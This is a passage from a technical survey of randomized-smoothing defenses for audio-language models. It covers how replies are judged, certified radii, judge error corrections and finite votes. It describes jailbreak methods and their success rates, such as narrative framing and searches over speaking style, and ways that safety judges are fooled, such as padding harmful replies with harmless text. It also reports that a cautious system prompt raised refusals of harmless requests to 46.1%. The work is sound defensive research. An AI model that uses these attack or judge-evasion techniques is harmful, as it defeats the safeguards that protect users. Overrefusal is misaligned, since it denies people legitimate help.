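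A harmless label is also weak evidence that the model refused a harmful request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 text answers in Chinese and Hindi that a judge had labeled non-harmful. Of these, 40.0% were genuine refusals, and another 51.5% either declined because of the language or failed to give a usable answer.

**Language-model judges.** The operator can choose what a general language model checks, such as whether a reply refuses or whether it gives the requested help. Ji and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide whether a reply refused. In a test on spoken replies, *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort each reply into one of nine intents, taking the majority of three answers. Its chance-corrected agreement on 200 audited items was 0.88. The certified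 version of their system then votes over 1,000 noise draws, but it adds the noise to the audio encoder's output, not to the waveform.

A language-model judge handles unusual wording much better than a list does, but it takes time and is another model that an attacker may be able to fool. Its mistakes also affect what the vote can prove.

The choice of judge can also change the reported results. Robey and colleagues used refusal phrases to judge one attack, Llama Guard for another and GPT-4 for two more, so differences in success rate between the attacks partly reflect the different judges.

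**Meaning groups.** Seferis and colleagues also give a method that needs no labels in advance. It builds up a list of groups as the replies come in:

1. Store the first reply as a group with one vote.
2. For each later reply, ask a second language model whether it means the same as any stored reply.
3. If it does, add one vote to that group. If not, store the reply as a new group with one vote.
4. At the end, return the stored reply from the group with the most votes.

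Grouping replies by meaning can protect the content of an answer, which the labels "refused" and "complied" cannot. The answers about Reading and Redding would go into different groups, and the larger group would win. This method needs more comparisons, up to 36 for nine replies that all differ. The result can also depend on the order of the replies. If reply B is close in meaning to both A and C, but A and C are not close to each other, starting with B gives one group and starting with A gives two.

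Refusals can lose the vote if the groups are too narrow. Suppose nine copies of the bank robbery request produce three replies of "I can't help with that", two warnings about the danger to bystanders, and four similar sets of instructions. If the second model treats the warnings as a separate answer, the instructions win with four votes against three and two, even though five of the nine replies refused. An operator who cares mainly about safety should therefore put all refusals into one group. Seferis and colleagues treat the harmful/harmless vote as a special case of their method with only two groups.

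### Voting without a judge

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a defense for models that take images or audio, generates ten replies, nine from noised copies of the input and one from the original. It uses RoBERTa, a small language model, to turn each reply into a vector, so that similar replies end up near each other. The k-means algorithm then splits the ten vectors into two clusters, and SmoothGuard returns the reply nearest to the center of the larger one. Su and colleagues define the noise for audio too, but ran their experiments on images.

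They expect the larger cluster to contain the normal replies and the smaller one to contain the replies corrupted by the attack, but the rule doesn't check this. The paper mentions sentiment analysis as part of the vote, but the formulas for choosing the reply include no sentiment score or refusal label.

The algorithm always makes two clusters, even if all ten replies agree. If all ten are refusals, it might separate the short ones from the long ones, but the user hears a refusal either way. Mixed replies are more of a problem. Suppose there are four short refusals, two long refusals that discuss bank robbery in detail, and four sets of instructions for robbing a bank. The algorithm may group these by topic and length, putting the four short refusals in one cluster and the six detailed replies in the other. The larger cluster then has instructions near its center, although six of the ten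 replies refused.

SmoothGuard's clustering also makes a certificate harder to obtain, because the theorem for classifiers does not apply directly. In an ordinary vote, a reply's label does not depend on the other replies, but in SmoothGuard the same reply can fall into the larger cluster in one batch and the smaller cluster in the next.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes RESTA, a defense for text models that chooses each of the first 20 tokens of a reply by vote. RESTA adds noise to the vectors that represent the user's words, which gives ten noised versions of the prompt. The model predicts the next token from each version, and the most common prediction is added to all ten. The model then finishes the reply from the original prompt and those 20 tokens.

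Because all the versions share one reply, there is nothing to align and no need for a judge. The method relies on the fact that a reply that opens with a refusal usually stays one. On Vicuna, Hase and colleagues compared RESTA with SmoothLLM against the attack that adds strings of odd characters:

| Defense | Attack success | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 61.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 27.8% |
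| RESTA, $\sigma = 0.8$ | 9% | 57.7% |
| RESTA, $\sigma = 1.0$ | 2% | 50.3% |

The win rate is the share, adjusted for length, of ordinary requests on which another language model preferred the reply to a reference reply. RESTA had a much higher win rate than SmoothLLM, and the type of noise seems to be the main reason. When Hase and colleagues kept the token vote but scrambled characters instead of adding noise to the vectors, the attack still succeeded 44% of the time.

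The same scheme could run on an audio-language model, with the noise added to the recording. But a token vote can split refusals just as meaning groups can. If three versions propose "Sorry", three propose "I" and four propose "Sure", then "Sure" wins with four votes out of ten, and the six versions that were about to refuse have to continue from it. Another weakness is that the scheme switches after 20 tokens to generating the rest of the reply from the unaltered attack.

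### Replies that fit no label

Noise can obscure a request, which makes replies that neither refuse nor comply more common. The table shows how three of the labeling methods classify replies to harmful requests, using Robey and colleagues' shorter phrase list.

| Reply | Refusal phrases | Harmful or harmless | Meaning groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I did not catch that" | complied | harmless | own group |
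| "Sorry, I did not catch that" | refused | harmless | same group as the line above |
| "I'm sorry, I shouldn't", then full instructions | refused | harmful | with the instructions, if the judge reads to the end |
| Advice on lending money, after a request about laundering it | complied | harmless | own group |
| A vague outline with warnings | complied | depends on the policy | depends on the judge |

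Replies like the one at the top of the table distorted some of Robey and colleagues' results. When they scrambled 20% of the characters, the model sometimes answered that the question did not make sense. The phrase list counted these replies as jailbreaks, so heavier scrambling appeared to make the defense worse.

Two labels are too few for the vague outline. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) uses four levels: a refusal, a harmless answer that gives nothing to act on, risky content with warnings, and plainly harmful content. A vote can still use this scale if the operator decides beforehand which levels count as "complied". The evaluation also checks whether the model understood the request before scoring safety, which would catch the advice about lending.

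A model that understands requests poorly can still be jailbroken. When *SpeechJBB* tested requests that switch between two languages mid-sentence, off-topic or uncomprehending replies to harmless requests rose from 4.6% to 16.7%, and the jailbreak rate on harmful requests also rose, from 16.4% to 20.9%. Models also sometimes refuse without understanding the request, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) calls these replies reflexive refusals. The paper tested nine models on spoken requests and checked whether they could identify the intended action and its harm. No open model understood more than about half of the harmful requests.

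How the vote treats confused replies can decide what the user hears. Suppose nine copies of a harmful request produce five replies of "I did not catch that", one refusal and three sets of instructions. If the system checks only for refusal phrases, it counts eight of the nine replies as "complied", and picking one of those eight at random returns the instructions three times in eight. If it leaves out the five confused replies, the vote is three to one for complying, and the user is certain to hear instructions. If it instead labels each reply harmful or harmless, the vote is six to three for harmless, and the user hears either the refusal or a request to repeat the question.

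If there were a third label, "not understood", it would win this vote with five of the nine copies, and the assistant would ask the user to repeat the request. An attacker could then try again with a new recording. But if harmless requests were often labelled "not understood", the operator could see that the noise was too loud. A count of harmless replies would hide this problem.

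## What can be proved about a judged reply

An audio-language model and its judge together form a classifier, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to the pair. Seferis and colleagues certify vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in the same way. The guarantee is sound but narrower than a phrase like "provably safe replies" suggests.

### One function from sound to label

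Fix the model, its decoding settings, the conversation so far and the judge. The reply to a recording $z$ can still vary, because the model draws its words at random. Let $h(z)$ be the probability that the judge labels the reply "refused". The smoothed system's refusal probability is the average of $h$ over all possible noised copies:

$$H(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

Answering and judging one noised copy is a random trial that succeeds with probability $H(x)$. We can therefore estimate $H(x)$ by counting labels, without knowing $h$ for any particular recording.

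The bell-curve bound for deterministic classifiers still holds under random decoding, with $p = H(x)$. In the deterministic proof, the recordings that lead to a refusal form a region, and the worst possible region lies on the near side of a flat sheet. With random decoding, a recording can be partly inside the region, for example when $h(z) = 0.8$. This does not help an attacker, even one who could design $h$. To lower the average of $h$ over the shifted cloud while keeping its average over the original cloud fixed, the attacker would move refusal probability away from recordings that are more common in the shifted cloud, relative to the original, and onto recordings that are less common there. This can continue until $h$ is 1 on one side of a flat sheet and 0 on the other, which is the deterministic worst case.

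Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for "any deterministic or random function". Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, write out the argument for functions with values between 0 and 1.

Random decoding can still reduce the certified radius. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.8 on every recording in the neighborhood of a request. Perturbations within that neighborhood don't change the probability of refusal, but because $p$ is 0.8, the certified radius is only $0.84\sigma$. If the same model always chose the most likely next word, it might refuse every time, which would give a much larger radius.

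The random choices also have to be fresh for each copy. If an operator reuses one random seed for all $n$ copies, the certificate applies only to the model running with that seed. A new model version, a different sampling temperature or an edited system prompt also changes $h$, so the old certificate no longer applies.

Any processing applied to the sound after the noise is added is also part of the function. Audio software often clips samples that exceed the allowed range, or rescales the whole recording. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* notes that the theorem still holds after such steps and gives the same radius around the same waveform, but the certificate then applies to the classifier with those steps included. In a keyword-spotting test at $\sigma = 0.0025$, 92% of recordings had a correct label and a nonzero radius without clipping, compared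 with 80% with it. The reported radii and signal-to-noise ratios imply that the recordings had an average level of 1, so clipping at 1 heavily distorted the speech as well as the noise.

The noise must follow the same distribution for the original and the attacked recording. Shamsaie and Modarressi train their spoken-dialogue model with noise whose shape depends on the current stretch of sound, but they freeze that shape when they compute certificates, because the proof would otherwise fail. An operator can easily violate this requirement by always setting the noise 15 dB below the speech, because $\sigma$ then depends on the loudness of the recording, which the attacker can change. Using a fixed $\sigma$ avoids the problem.

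Finally, the guarantee applies to the smoothed system. The computed radius is not necessarily a lower bound on the original model's robustness, although Seferis and colleagues write at one point that it is. For example, Peri and colleagues' speech models were stable enough under random noise that smoothed versions could well have been certified, yet very faint attacks succeeded against the original models.

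### What a certified label leaves open

A certificate for "refused" covers only the refusal itself. The wording, the reasons given and the alternatives offered can all change from one recording to the next. This matters little for refusals, but a certificate for "complied" would still hold if an attack made the assistant give a fraudulent phone number instead of a bank's opening hours.

Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful/harmless version of their method returns a label instead of the original model's answer. This difference disappears when the answer is itself one of a few options. In their example, a robot's model outputs commands such as "gripper-open" or "base-stop". The command is then the label, so a certificate covers everything the robot does in response. A voice assistant that only switches lights on and off could get the same protection.

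For open answers, Seferis and colleagues propose to certify the largest group of replies with the same meaning. Their groups can depend on the order of the replies, so the model and judge no longer form a fixed function from sound to label. The operator can solve this by picking one reply from a first batch as a reference, then drawing a second batch and judging only whether each reply means the same as the reference. That gives two labels, and the theorem applies directly. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a method for text, has a related difficulty. It discards noised prompts outside the largest meaning cluster before the vote, so any certificate applies to the filtered vote.

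Even with a fixed reference, the certificate guarantees only that the reply stays the same. If the model consistently gives the wrong opening hours, that wrong answer can still be certified.

### When the judge is wrong

The vote counts the judge's labels, and judges make mistakes. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge labels the reply to a noised copy "harmless", and let $p$ now be the probability that the reply really is harmless. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge errs with the same probability $e$ on both kinds of reply. A "harmless" label then arises either from a harmless reply judged correctly or from a harmful one judged wrongly:

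$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + p(1-2e)$$

Solving for $p$ gives their correction:

$$p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

If the judge passes 80% of replies and errs 10% of the time on both harmless and harmful ones, the true share of harmless replies is 87.5%. Equal error rates always pull the share the judge passes, $q$, toward one half. This makes a real majority look smaller, so a certificate computed from $q$ is cautious. Seferis and colleagues conclude that an operator who knows only that the error rate is below one half can safely use $q$ without correcting it.

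The corrected estimate of $p$ rises with $e$, so an operator who enters an upper limit for the error rate instead of its true value will overstate both $p$ and the radius. With $q = 0.8$ and a true error rate of 2%, $p$ is 0.81 and the radius is $0.89\sigma$. Entering 10% to be safe gives 0.875 and $1.15\sigma$.

The more serious problem is the assumption of equal errors. Suppose the judge labels 30% of harmful replies harmless and never flags a harmless one. If it labels 60% of all replies harmless, then out of every 100 replies, 43 are harmless and 57 are harmful, and the judge mislabels 17 of the harmful ones. The vote declares the output harmless even though most replies are harmful. The judge is wrong on only 17% of replies, far below the permitted one half, but putting that 17% into the equal-error formula gives $p = 0.65$, so the operator would wrongly certify a harmless majority.

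For unequal errors, let $a$ be the share of harmful replies that the judge passes (its miss rate) and $b$ the share of harmless replies that it flags (its false alarm rate). The same reasoning gives

$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a, \qquad p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}$$

This is a standard correction for imperfect screening tests, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to benchmark scores in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In their example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so its raw score is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. In general, the crossover is at $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the rate of accepting wrong answers and $b$ is the rate of rejecting right ones. When the two rates are equal, the crossover is one half, so any raw score above one half understates the true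 accuracy. This is why the claim by Seferis and colleagues holds in their setting. It also holds whenever $b$ is greater than $a$. When $a$ is greater, the raw score can be above one half even though the true accuracy is below it.

Real judges fall on both sides of this line. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless text replies labelled by humans. Another language model then rewrote the replies as stories, and people confirmed that the correct labels still applied. The break-even columns below, calculated from the judges' error rates, give the share of replies labelled "harmless" when only half of the replies really are harmless.

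| Judge | Misses / false alarms, original replies | Break-even | Misses / false alarms, as stories | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% / 22% | 45% | 36% / 14% | 61% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% / 10% | 70% | 70% / 4% | 83% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% / 12% | 46% | 2% / 18% | 42% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 45% | 12% / 6% | 53% |

On the original replies, an operator could trust a simple majority from every judge except ShieldGemma, but on stories only from LLaMA Guard. The error rates are rough, because there are 50 replies of each kind and one reply moves a rate by two points. The shift in the HarmBench judge is still large, and it matters for spoken jailbreaks because some of them ask for a story.

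Judges may do much worse on replies to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on a balanced set of 2,746 replies to attacked and direct harmful prompts. The HarmBench judge, for example, was right on 45% of one model's replies to direct prompts and 58% of another's. Neither moving the decision threshold nor pooling several judges helped, and on some topics nearly all the judges gave the same wrong label. However, people labeled only replies that a first judge had flagged as harmful, so the set left out most plain refusals, which any judge should recognize. A vote in which nearly every copy produces a plain refusal is an easier case for a judge.

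Seferis and colleagues used Gemma 2, a general language model with 9 billion parameters, as their judge and did not measure its error rates. They gave it only the reply, without the request. A reply such as "Yes, that amount would be enough" looks harmless whatever the user asked, so this setup probably increases misses more than false alarms.

An operator can measure $a$ and $b$ on a sample that people have labeled, but these error rates may not hold for another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing them requires the judge to behave the same way on both models' replies. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable for weak judges, because $1-a-b$ is then close to zero and small errors in the measured rates cause large errors in $p$.

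A simpler correction needs only an upper limit on the miss rate. Assume the least favorable case, in which the judge raises no false alarms. It then passes a share $p + (1-p)a$ of the replies, so

$$p \ge \frac{q-a}{1-a}$$

This bound gets smaller as $a$ grows, unlike the equal-error formula, so overestimating $a$ is safe. The table shows the certified radius after this correction, using the Clopper-Pearson lower bound for $q$ with an error risk of 0.001.

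| Upper limit on miss rate | All 100 copies labeled harmless ($q \ge 0.933$) | 95 of 100 ($q \ge 0.845$) | Any sample with $q \ge 0.60$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.50\sigma$ | $1.01\sigma$ | $0.25\sigma$ |
| 10% | $1.45\sigma$ | $0.94\sigma$ | $0.14\sigma$ |
| 30% | $1.31\sigma$ | $0.77\sigma$ | none |
| 50% | $1.11\sigma$ | $0.49\sigma$ | none |

When the judge's labels are nearly unanimous, even a poor judge weakens the guarantee only slightly. A narrow majority proves nothing unless the judge is accurate, and people must label many replies to establish that. If they collect 100 harmful replies and the judge catches every one, the Clopper-Pearson method, at the same 99.9% confidence, shows only that the judge's miss rate is below 6.7%. The bounds on the vote and the miss rate each carry a 0.001 risk of error, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 0.002.

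The correction also makes the certificate hold against attacks that fool the judge. A certificate computed from $q$ guarantees only that the judge's majority label will not change, and an attack could turn the replies harmful while keeping that label the same. In text, Eiras and colleagues made WildGuard miss every harmful reply by putting harmless passages before and after each one. A certificate computed from the corrected $p$ guarantees that, within its radius, most replies remain harmless, even if the judge mislabels them. The miss rate has to hold only for replies to noised copies of the recording that the operator certified, not for every attacked version of it.

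The user hears only one reply, which may be harmful even if most of the replies are harmless. If 74% of the replies are harmless and the judge labels 30% of the harmful ones harmless, then about one in ten of the replies labeled harmless is harmful. SmoothLLM returns a random reply with the winning label, so it would play a harmful one that often even when the vote is correct.

### A finite vote

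An assistant has to answer from a few noised copies, and a vote that small can pick the wrong label even when the change to the request is well inside the certified radius. For the rest of the calculations, we assume a perfect judge, so $p$ is again the probability of the winning label. The table gives the worst case for a vote over nine copies when $p = 0.95$.

| Size of perturbation | Refusal probability per copy | Nine-copy vote refuses | At least one failure in ten attempts |
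|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 0.87 | 99.7% | 3% |
| $\sigma$ | 0.74 | 94% | 44% |
| $1.5\sigma$ | 0.56 | 64% | 99% |

The last column matters because the noise is fresh each time, so an attacker can replay the same recording in the hope that one draw gets past the vote. More copies help a lot in the middle of the range. With 25 copies and a perturbation of size $\sigma$, the vote yields a refusal 99.5% of the time, and the chance of a failure in ten attempts drops to about 5%.

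An operator can build this into the certificate. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning label keeps a margin over the others. If a vote needs a per-copy probability of at least $t$ to be reliable, the formula for a changed voting threshold applies, with $t$ in place of $1-\gamma$:

$$R_t = \sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(t)\right]$$

A nine-copy vote refuses at least 99% of the time when $t$ is 0.83, and a 25-copy vote does so when $t$ is 0.72. For the request with $p = 0.95$, the radius shrinks from $1.645\sigma$ to $0.69\sigma$ with nine copies and to $1.07\sigma$ with 25. These smaller radii are more useful than the usual one because they describe what the assistant does in a single exchange.

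Cohen and colleagues' prediction routine withholds the label when a vote is close. At their error risk of 0.001, it would always withhold the label with nine copies, because a fair coin gives nine identical results in a row about 0.4% of the time. The routine needs at least 11 copies, and with 11 the vote must be unanimous. Cohen and colleagues also warn that an attacker can force the routine to withhold the label by choosing a perturbation just inside the certified radius, where the labels split almost evenly. If the assistant refuses whenever the label is withheld, this attack can block harmless requests but cannot extract harmful help.

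### A fixed conversation

Seferis and colleagues add noise to the image and keep the written prompt fixed. Shamsaie and Modarressi likewise define the probability of each reply for a given conversation history. Each certificate therefore holds for one history and does not cover an attacker who can alter it. Shamsaie and Modarressi describe this threat for assistants that listen continuously, where an attacker can corrupt the dialogue state early and exploit it later.

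Certifying every turn separately does not certify the whole conversation. Suppose an attacker adds a faint sound to a harmless first question. The certified label "complied" stays the same, but the wording of the answer may change, and that wording becomes part of the history for the second question. If it does change, a certificate computed for the second question under the old history no longer applies. The operator would have to compute a new certificate after each reply, and it would cover only changes to the newest recording.

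Alternatively, an operator could treat all the user's recordings as one long input, add noise to all of them and rerun the whole conversation for each noised copy. The theorem would apply, with one perturbation limit for the whole conversation. If $p = 0.95$, that limit is a radius of $1.645\sigma$. A perturbation of size $1.3\sigma$ in a single turn would be inside the radius, but perturbations of that size in two turns would have a combined norm of $1.84\sigma$ and fall outside it. This scheme also requires the user's words to be fixed in advance. In a real conversation, the second question often depends on the first answer, and the first answer would differ between reruns.

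A similar problem arises when the attacker can change both the text and another input. Delattre and colleagues prove that separate certificates for text and images do not generally combine into a certificate for both, since two changes can each be within their own limit and still change the label together. Their example is a picture and a caption that are each harmless but offensive as a pair. Their method covers joint changes by adding noise to both inputs and analyzing them in a single proof. A voice assistant that also reads web pages or messages would need a similar method, because an attacker may be able to change that text as well as add sound.

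### Certifying the wrong answer

The theorem guarantees that a small enough perturbation won't change the winning label, but that label may be wrong. If the model complies with a harmful request on 95% of noised copies of an untampered recording, the smoothed system is guaranteed to keep complying under every perturbation smaller than $1.645\sigma$. Feng and colleagues found such unsafe answers even without an attack. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of inputs whose label is both correct and certified. On ImageNet, 49% of photographs met both conditions at a radius of 0.5.

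When an operator certifies an incoming recording, it may already contain an attack. A certificate for "complied" guarantees that every recording within the certified radius gets that label, including the original if the attack changed it by less than the radius. It does not show whether the assistant should have answered the original request.

Seferis and colleagues found certified harmful answers in their experiment on images. They gave LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, harmful written prompts from Qi and colleagues, who had attacked such models by altering an accompanying picture. Seferis and colleagues left the prompts unchanged and added Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ to the picture. They sampled replies at the default settings, and Gemma 2 then labeled each reply harmful or harmless. They used up to 10,000 noised copies and an error risk of 0.001.

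They show detailed results for four randomly chosen prompts. Prompts 2, 6 and 10 received certificates for harmless replies. Prompt 7 did not, because most of the replies were harmful. But their published procedure certifies whichever label has the majority, so given a clear harmful majority, it would have certified the label "harmful" with a positive radius rather than abstaining. Counting prompt 7 as a failure requires knowing that the correct label is "harmless", which the experimenters did because they chose the prompts.

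Across all the prompts, the average radius at the largest sample size was similar to that of image classifiers. The results include radii and certified accuracies but no attack success rates for the smoothed model, so they do not show how it would fare against perturbations beyond the certified range. Seferis and colleagues repeated the experiment with noise levels of 0.25 and 1, and with a second model, Llama 3.2. For Llama, the probability of a harmless reply was closer to 1 across the prompts, which they attribute to its stronger safety training.

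## Which attacks the guarantee covers

### The radius in decibels

A certified radius is an L2 norm, which does not show how loud a covered sound can be. For example, a five-second request recorded at 16,000 samples per second has 80,000 samples. If the average (root-mean-square) speech level is 0.05, the speech has a norm of $0.05\sqrt{80{,}000}$, or about 14.1. The noise added to each copy, with $\sigma = 0.01$, has a norm of about 2.8, a fifth of the speech norm, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 14 dB.

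Suppose an operator runs 1,000 noised copies and every one leads to a refusal, which is the best possible outcome. At an error risk of 0.001, the lower bound on $p$ is 0.993 and the certified radius is $2.46\sigma$, or about 0.025. A perturbation of that size has a signal-to-noise ratio of

$$20 \log_{10} \frac{14.1}{0.025} \approx 55 \text{ dB}$$

The certificate covers added sounds at least 55 dB fainter than the speech. Conversation measures roughly 60 dB on a sound-level meter, so the loudest covered sound would measure about 5 dB, near the limit of human hearing in a silent room.

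The jailbreaks that Peri and colleagues ran on their speech models averaged 62 to 68 dB below the speech, between a quarter and a half of this radius. If the model refuses all 1,000 noised copies of a five-second request, an attack that faint cannot overturn the smoothed system's refusal. But those speech models were undefended, so the attacks did not need to be louder. An assistant that answers from a few copies also has a smaller margin. For the request with $p = 0.95$, a nine-copy vote is 99% reliable only up to $0.69\sigma$, which is 66 dB below the speech.

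Louder attacks are far outside the radius. In Olivier and Raj's experiments, the sounds that made an undefended recognizer transcribe a chosen sentence averaged 27 dB below the speech. In this example, such a sound has a norm of 0.63, about 26 times the radius. Covering it at the same $\sigma$ would take more than $10^{869}$ copies, all leading to refusals.

The alternative is to make $\sigma$ 26 times larger, which puts the noise about 14 dB above the speech. This $\sigma$ would be 13 times the 0.02 at which DeepSpeech2, without noise training, already got 63% of words wrong. A valid certificate might be easy to get at that level even if the assistant were useless. If the noise drowned out the speech, the model would answer every request with some version of "I did not catch that", and a judge that only separates harmful from harmless replies would count them all as harmless.

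### Why the noise has to be so much louder than the attack

For speech of a given loudness, three quantities determine the signal-to-noise ratio at the edge of the certificate:

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{radius}} = \text{SNR}_{\text{noise}} + 10\log_{10} T - 20\log_{10}\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

In the example, these terms are 14, 49 and 8 dB, and $14 + 49 - 8 = 55$. The large middle term comes from $T$, the number of samples. The defender has to spread noise over every direction, so every sample gets its own noise and the total noise energy grows in proportion to $T$. The attacker can put all of the attack's energy into one direction. The radius depends only on $\sigma$ and $p$ because the proof uses only the noise along that direction, which has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ whether the recording has ten samples or 80,000.

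A longer request therefore gets less protection relative to its loudness. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, one-second spoken keywords and five-second environmental sounds had the same median radius, 0.008, when the recordings were equally loud and $\sigma$ was the same. In decibels, that was 84 dB for the keywords and 91 dB for the longer recordings. The 7 dB difference is what the formula gives for five times as many samples.

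The radius limits the total energy of the added sound, not its loudness at any one moment. If an attacker concentrates all the energy in a hundredth of a second, the guarantee still covers a burst as loud as 28 dB below the average speech level. The radius also treats all frequencies alike, although speech hides some added sounds from a listener much better than others. Shamsaie and Modarressi certify a speech codec's internal representation instead of the waveform, but their certificate covers added sounds only up to about 26 dB below the level at which the speech would hide them. Their attacks range from 20 dB below that level up to the level itself.

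Certificates for representations other than the waveform can also look stronger than they are. In the environmental-sound test at $\sigma = 0.02$, adding noise to a spectrogram-like representation gave 68.4% of recordings a correct label and a nonzero radius, compared with 65.5% for adding noise to the waveform. Since many waveforms can produce the same spectrogram, the spectrogram radius does not give a limit on the sound an attacker may add.

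### Outside the radius

An attack larger than the radius may still fail, because a real model is rarely the worst case the theorem allows for. Proving a larger radius would require more information about the model, such as a limit on how quickly its output can change.

Measured protection can extend well beyond the certificate. Targeted attacks had to reach 14 dB to succeed against Olivier and Raj's noise-trained recognizer at $\sigma = 0.01$, which is about 40 dB louder than anything a 1,000-copy certificate would cover for the five-second request. A better attack could reduce that margin, because only the certified range is guaranteed against every attack.

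### Changes that no small ball contains

Two recordings can sound alike and still be far apart as lists of numbers. Raising the volume by 1% changes every sample by 1%, a perturbation 40 dB below the signal. The certificate in the example covers a volume change of only 0.17%. A small delay can have an even larger effect. If the recording were a steady 200 Hz hum, delaying it by one sample (1/16,000 of a second) would move it 45 times the certified radius.

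A different voice or accent changes the waveform even more. When a second person says the same words equally loudly, the two waveforms are almost uncorrelated, so their difference is about 3 dB louder than either one.

| Change to the five-second recording | SNR | Size relative to the certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Peri and colleagues' average attacks | 62–68 dB | 0.2–0.5 |
| Largest certified perturbation | 55 dB | 1 |
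| Volume raised by 1% | 40 dB | 6 |
| Targeted attack on the recognizer | 27 dB | 26 |
| One-sample delay of a 200 Hz hum | 22 dB | 45 |
| Same words in another voice | −3 dB | about 800 |

These distances show that the certificate covers only a small part of what a listener would call "the same request." They don't measure danger, since a small change in volume would rarely make a model comply.

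The theorem compares only recordings of equal length, so it does not directly cover attacks that insert or lengthen audio. An operator could pad every recording with silence to a fixed length. Half a second of sound added in the silent part would then count as a perturbation, and the certificate would cover it if it stayed about 45 dB below the speech level. Sound inserted near the beginning would also shift all the speech after it, which is usually a far larger change.

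A sound that someone else plays in the room fits the theorem better, since it adds to the speech at the microphone. But the guarantee would cover it only if it arrived 55 dB below the speech, and the background noise of a quiet room is typically louder than that.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give guarantees for other sets of changes. To cover a new voice or a rewording, the noise would presumably have to vary the voice or the wording at random. Ji and colleagues' semantic smoothing varies the wording of text prompts, but it provides no such guarantee.

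### How well these attacks work on audio models

Feng and colleagues tried several such changes on their ten open audio-language models.

| Attack, without any defense | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| Request mixed with harmless material | 16.5% |
| Jailbreak prompt read aloud | 17.6% |
| Search over audio effects, up to 20 tries | 22.3% |
| Request placed in a story or similar narrative | 37.6% |
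| Search over speaking styles, up to 20 tries | 45.8% |

The narrative attack is semantic because it works through the framing of the request. Noise that leaves the words intelligible also preserves the framing. If the model complies with most noised copies, the vote returns a compliant reply, and the operator could even obtain a certificate for it.

The search over speaking styles varies properties such as accent, emotion, age and speaking rate, and sometimes the language. It counts as a success if any of 20 recordings gets an unsafe reply, so its 45.8% success rate is not directly comparable with the narrative attack's 37.6%. If each recording had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 3% would produce the 45.8% rate.

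It is hard to predict from Feng and colleagues' success rates whether smoothing would help, because the rates do not distinguish rare lapses from voices that reliably get a harmful answer. If most of the successes were rare lapses, a vote could prevent them, because most copies of each recording would still lead to a refusal. If certain voices reliably get a harmful answer, the vote would return that answer.

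VoiceShield, another defense that filters incoming audio, cut the narrative attack's success rate to 16.2% but barely affected the style search, which still succeeded 44.1% of the time. A different defense, a system prompt telling the model to be careful, cut the style search's success rate to 9.8% and the average over all five attacks from 24.5% to 6.4%. But with that prompt, the models refused 46.1% of harmless requests, up from 17.1%. A speech synthesizer read all the requests aloud from a text benchmark, so the rates may differ for real speakers and for commercial assistants.

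### SmoothLLM's guarantee

Researchers have studied semantic attacks more thoroughly in text, where Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee for SmoothLLM. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the attack except its size, while the SmoothLLM guarantee assumes that the attack is fragile. Robey and colleagues call an attack string $k$-unstable if it fails whenever at least $k$ of its characters have changed, and works otherwise.

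Suppose a prompt has $m$ characters, of which $m_S$ belong to the attack string, and SmoothLLM picks $M$ characters of the prompt at random and replaces them. One copy leads to a refusal if at least $k$ of the replacements fall in the attack string. The refusal probability is therefore one minus the chance that fewer than $k$ do:

$$r = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{\binom{M}{j}\binom{m-M}{m_S-j}}{\binom{m}{m_S}}$$

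(A small correction accounts for replacements that happen to match the old character.) The probability that the vote yields a refusal then follows from $r$ and $N$, as for any majority vote.

Robey and colleagues' attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. Changing 10% of the characters alters 16. With ten copies, ties counting as refusals and an alphabet of 100 characters, the formula gives:

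| Changes needed to break the attack ($k$) | One copy refuses | Ten-copy vote refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 39% | 34% |
| 17 or more | 0% | 0% |

The guarantee goes from excellent to worthless over a small range of $k$, and an operator does not know $k$ for an attack nobody has seen yet. A persuasive prompt in ordinary language may have no useful $k$, because a few misspelled words do not change its meaning.

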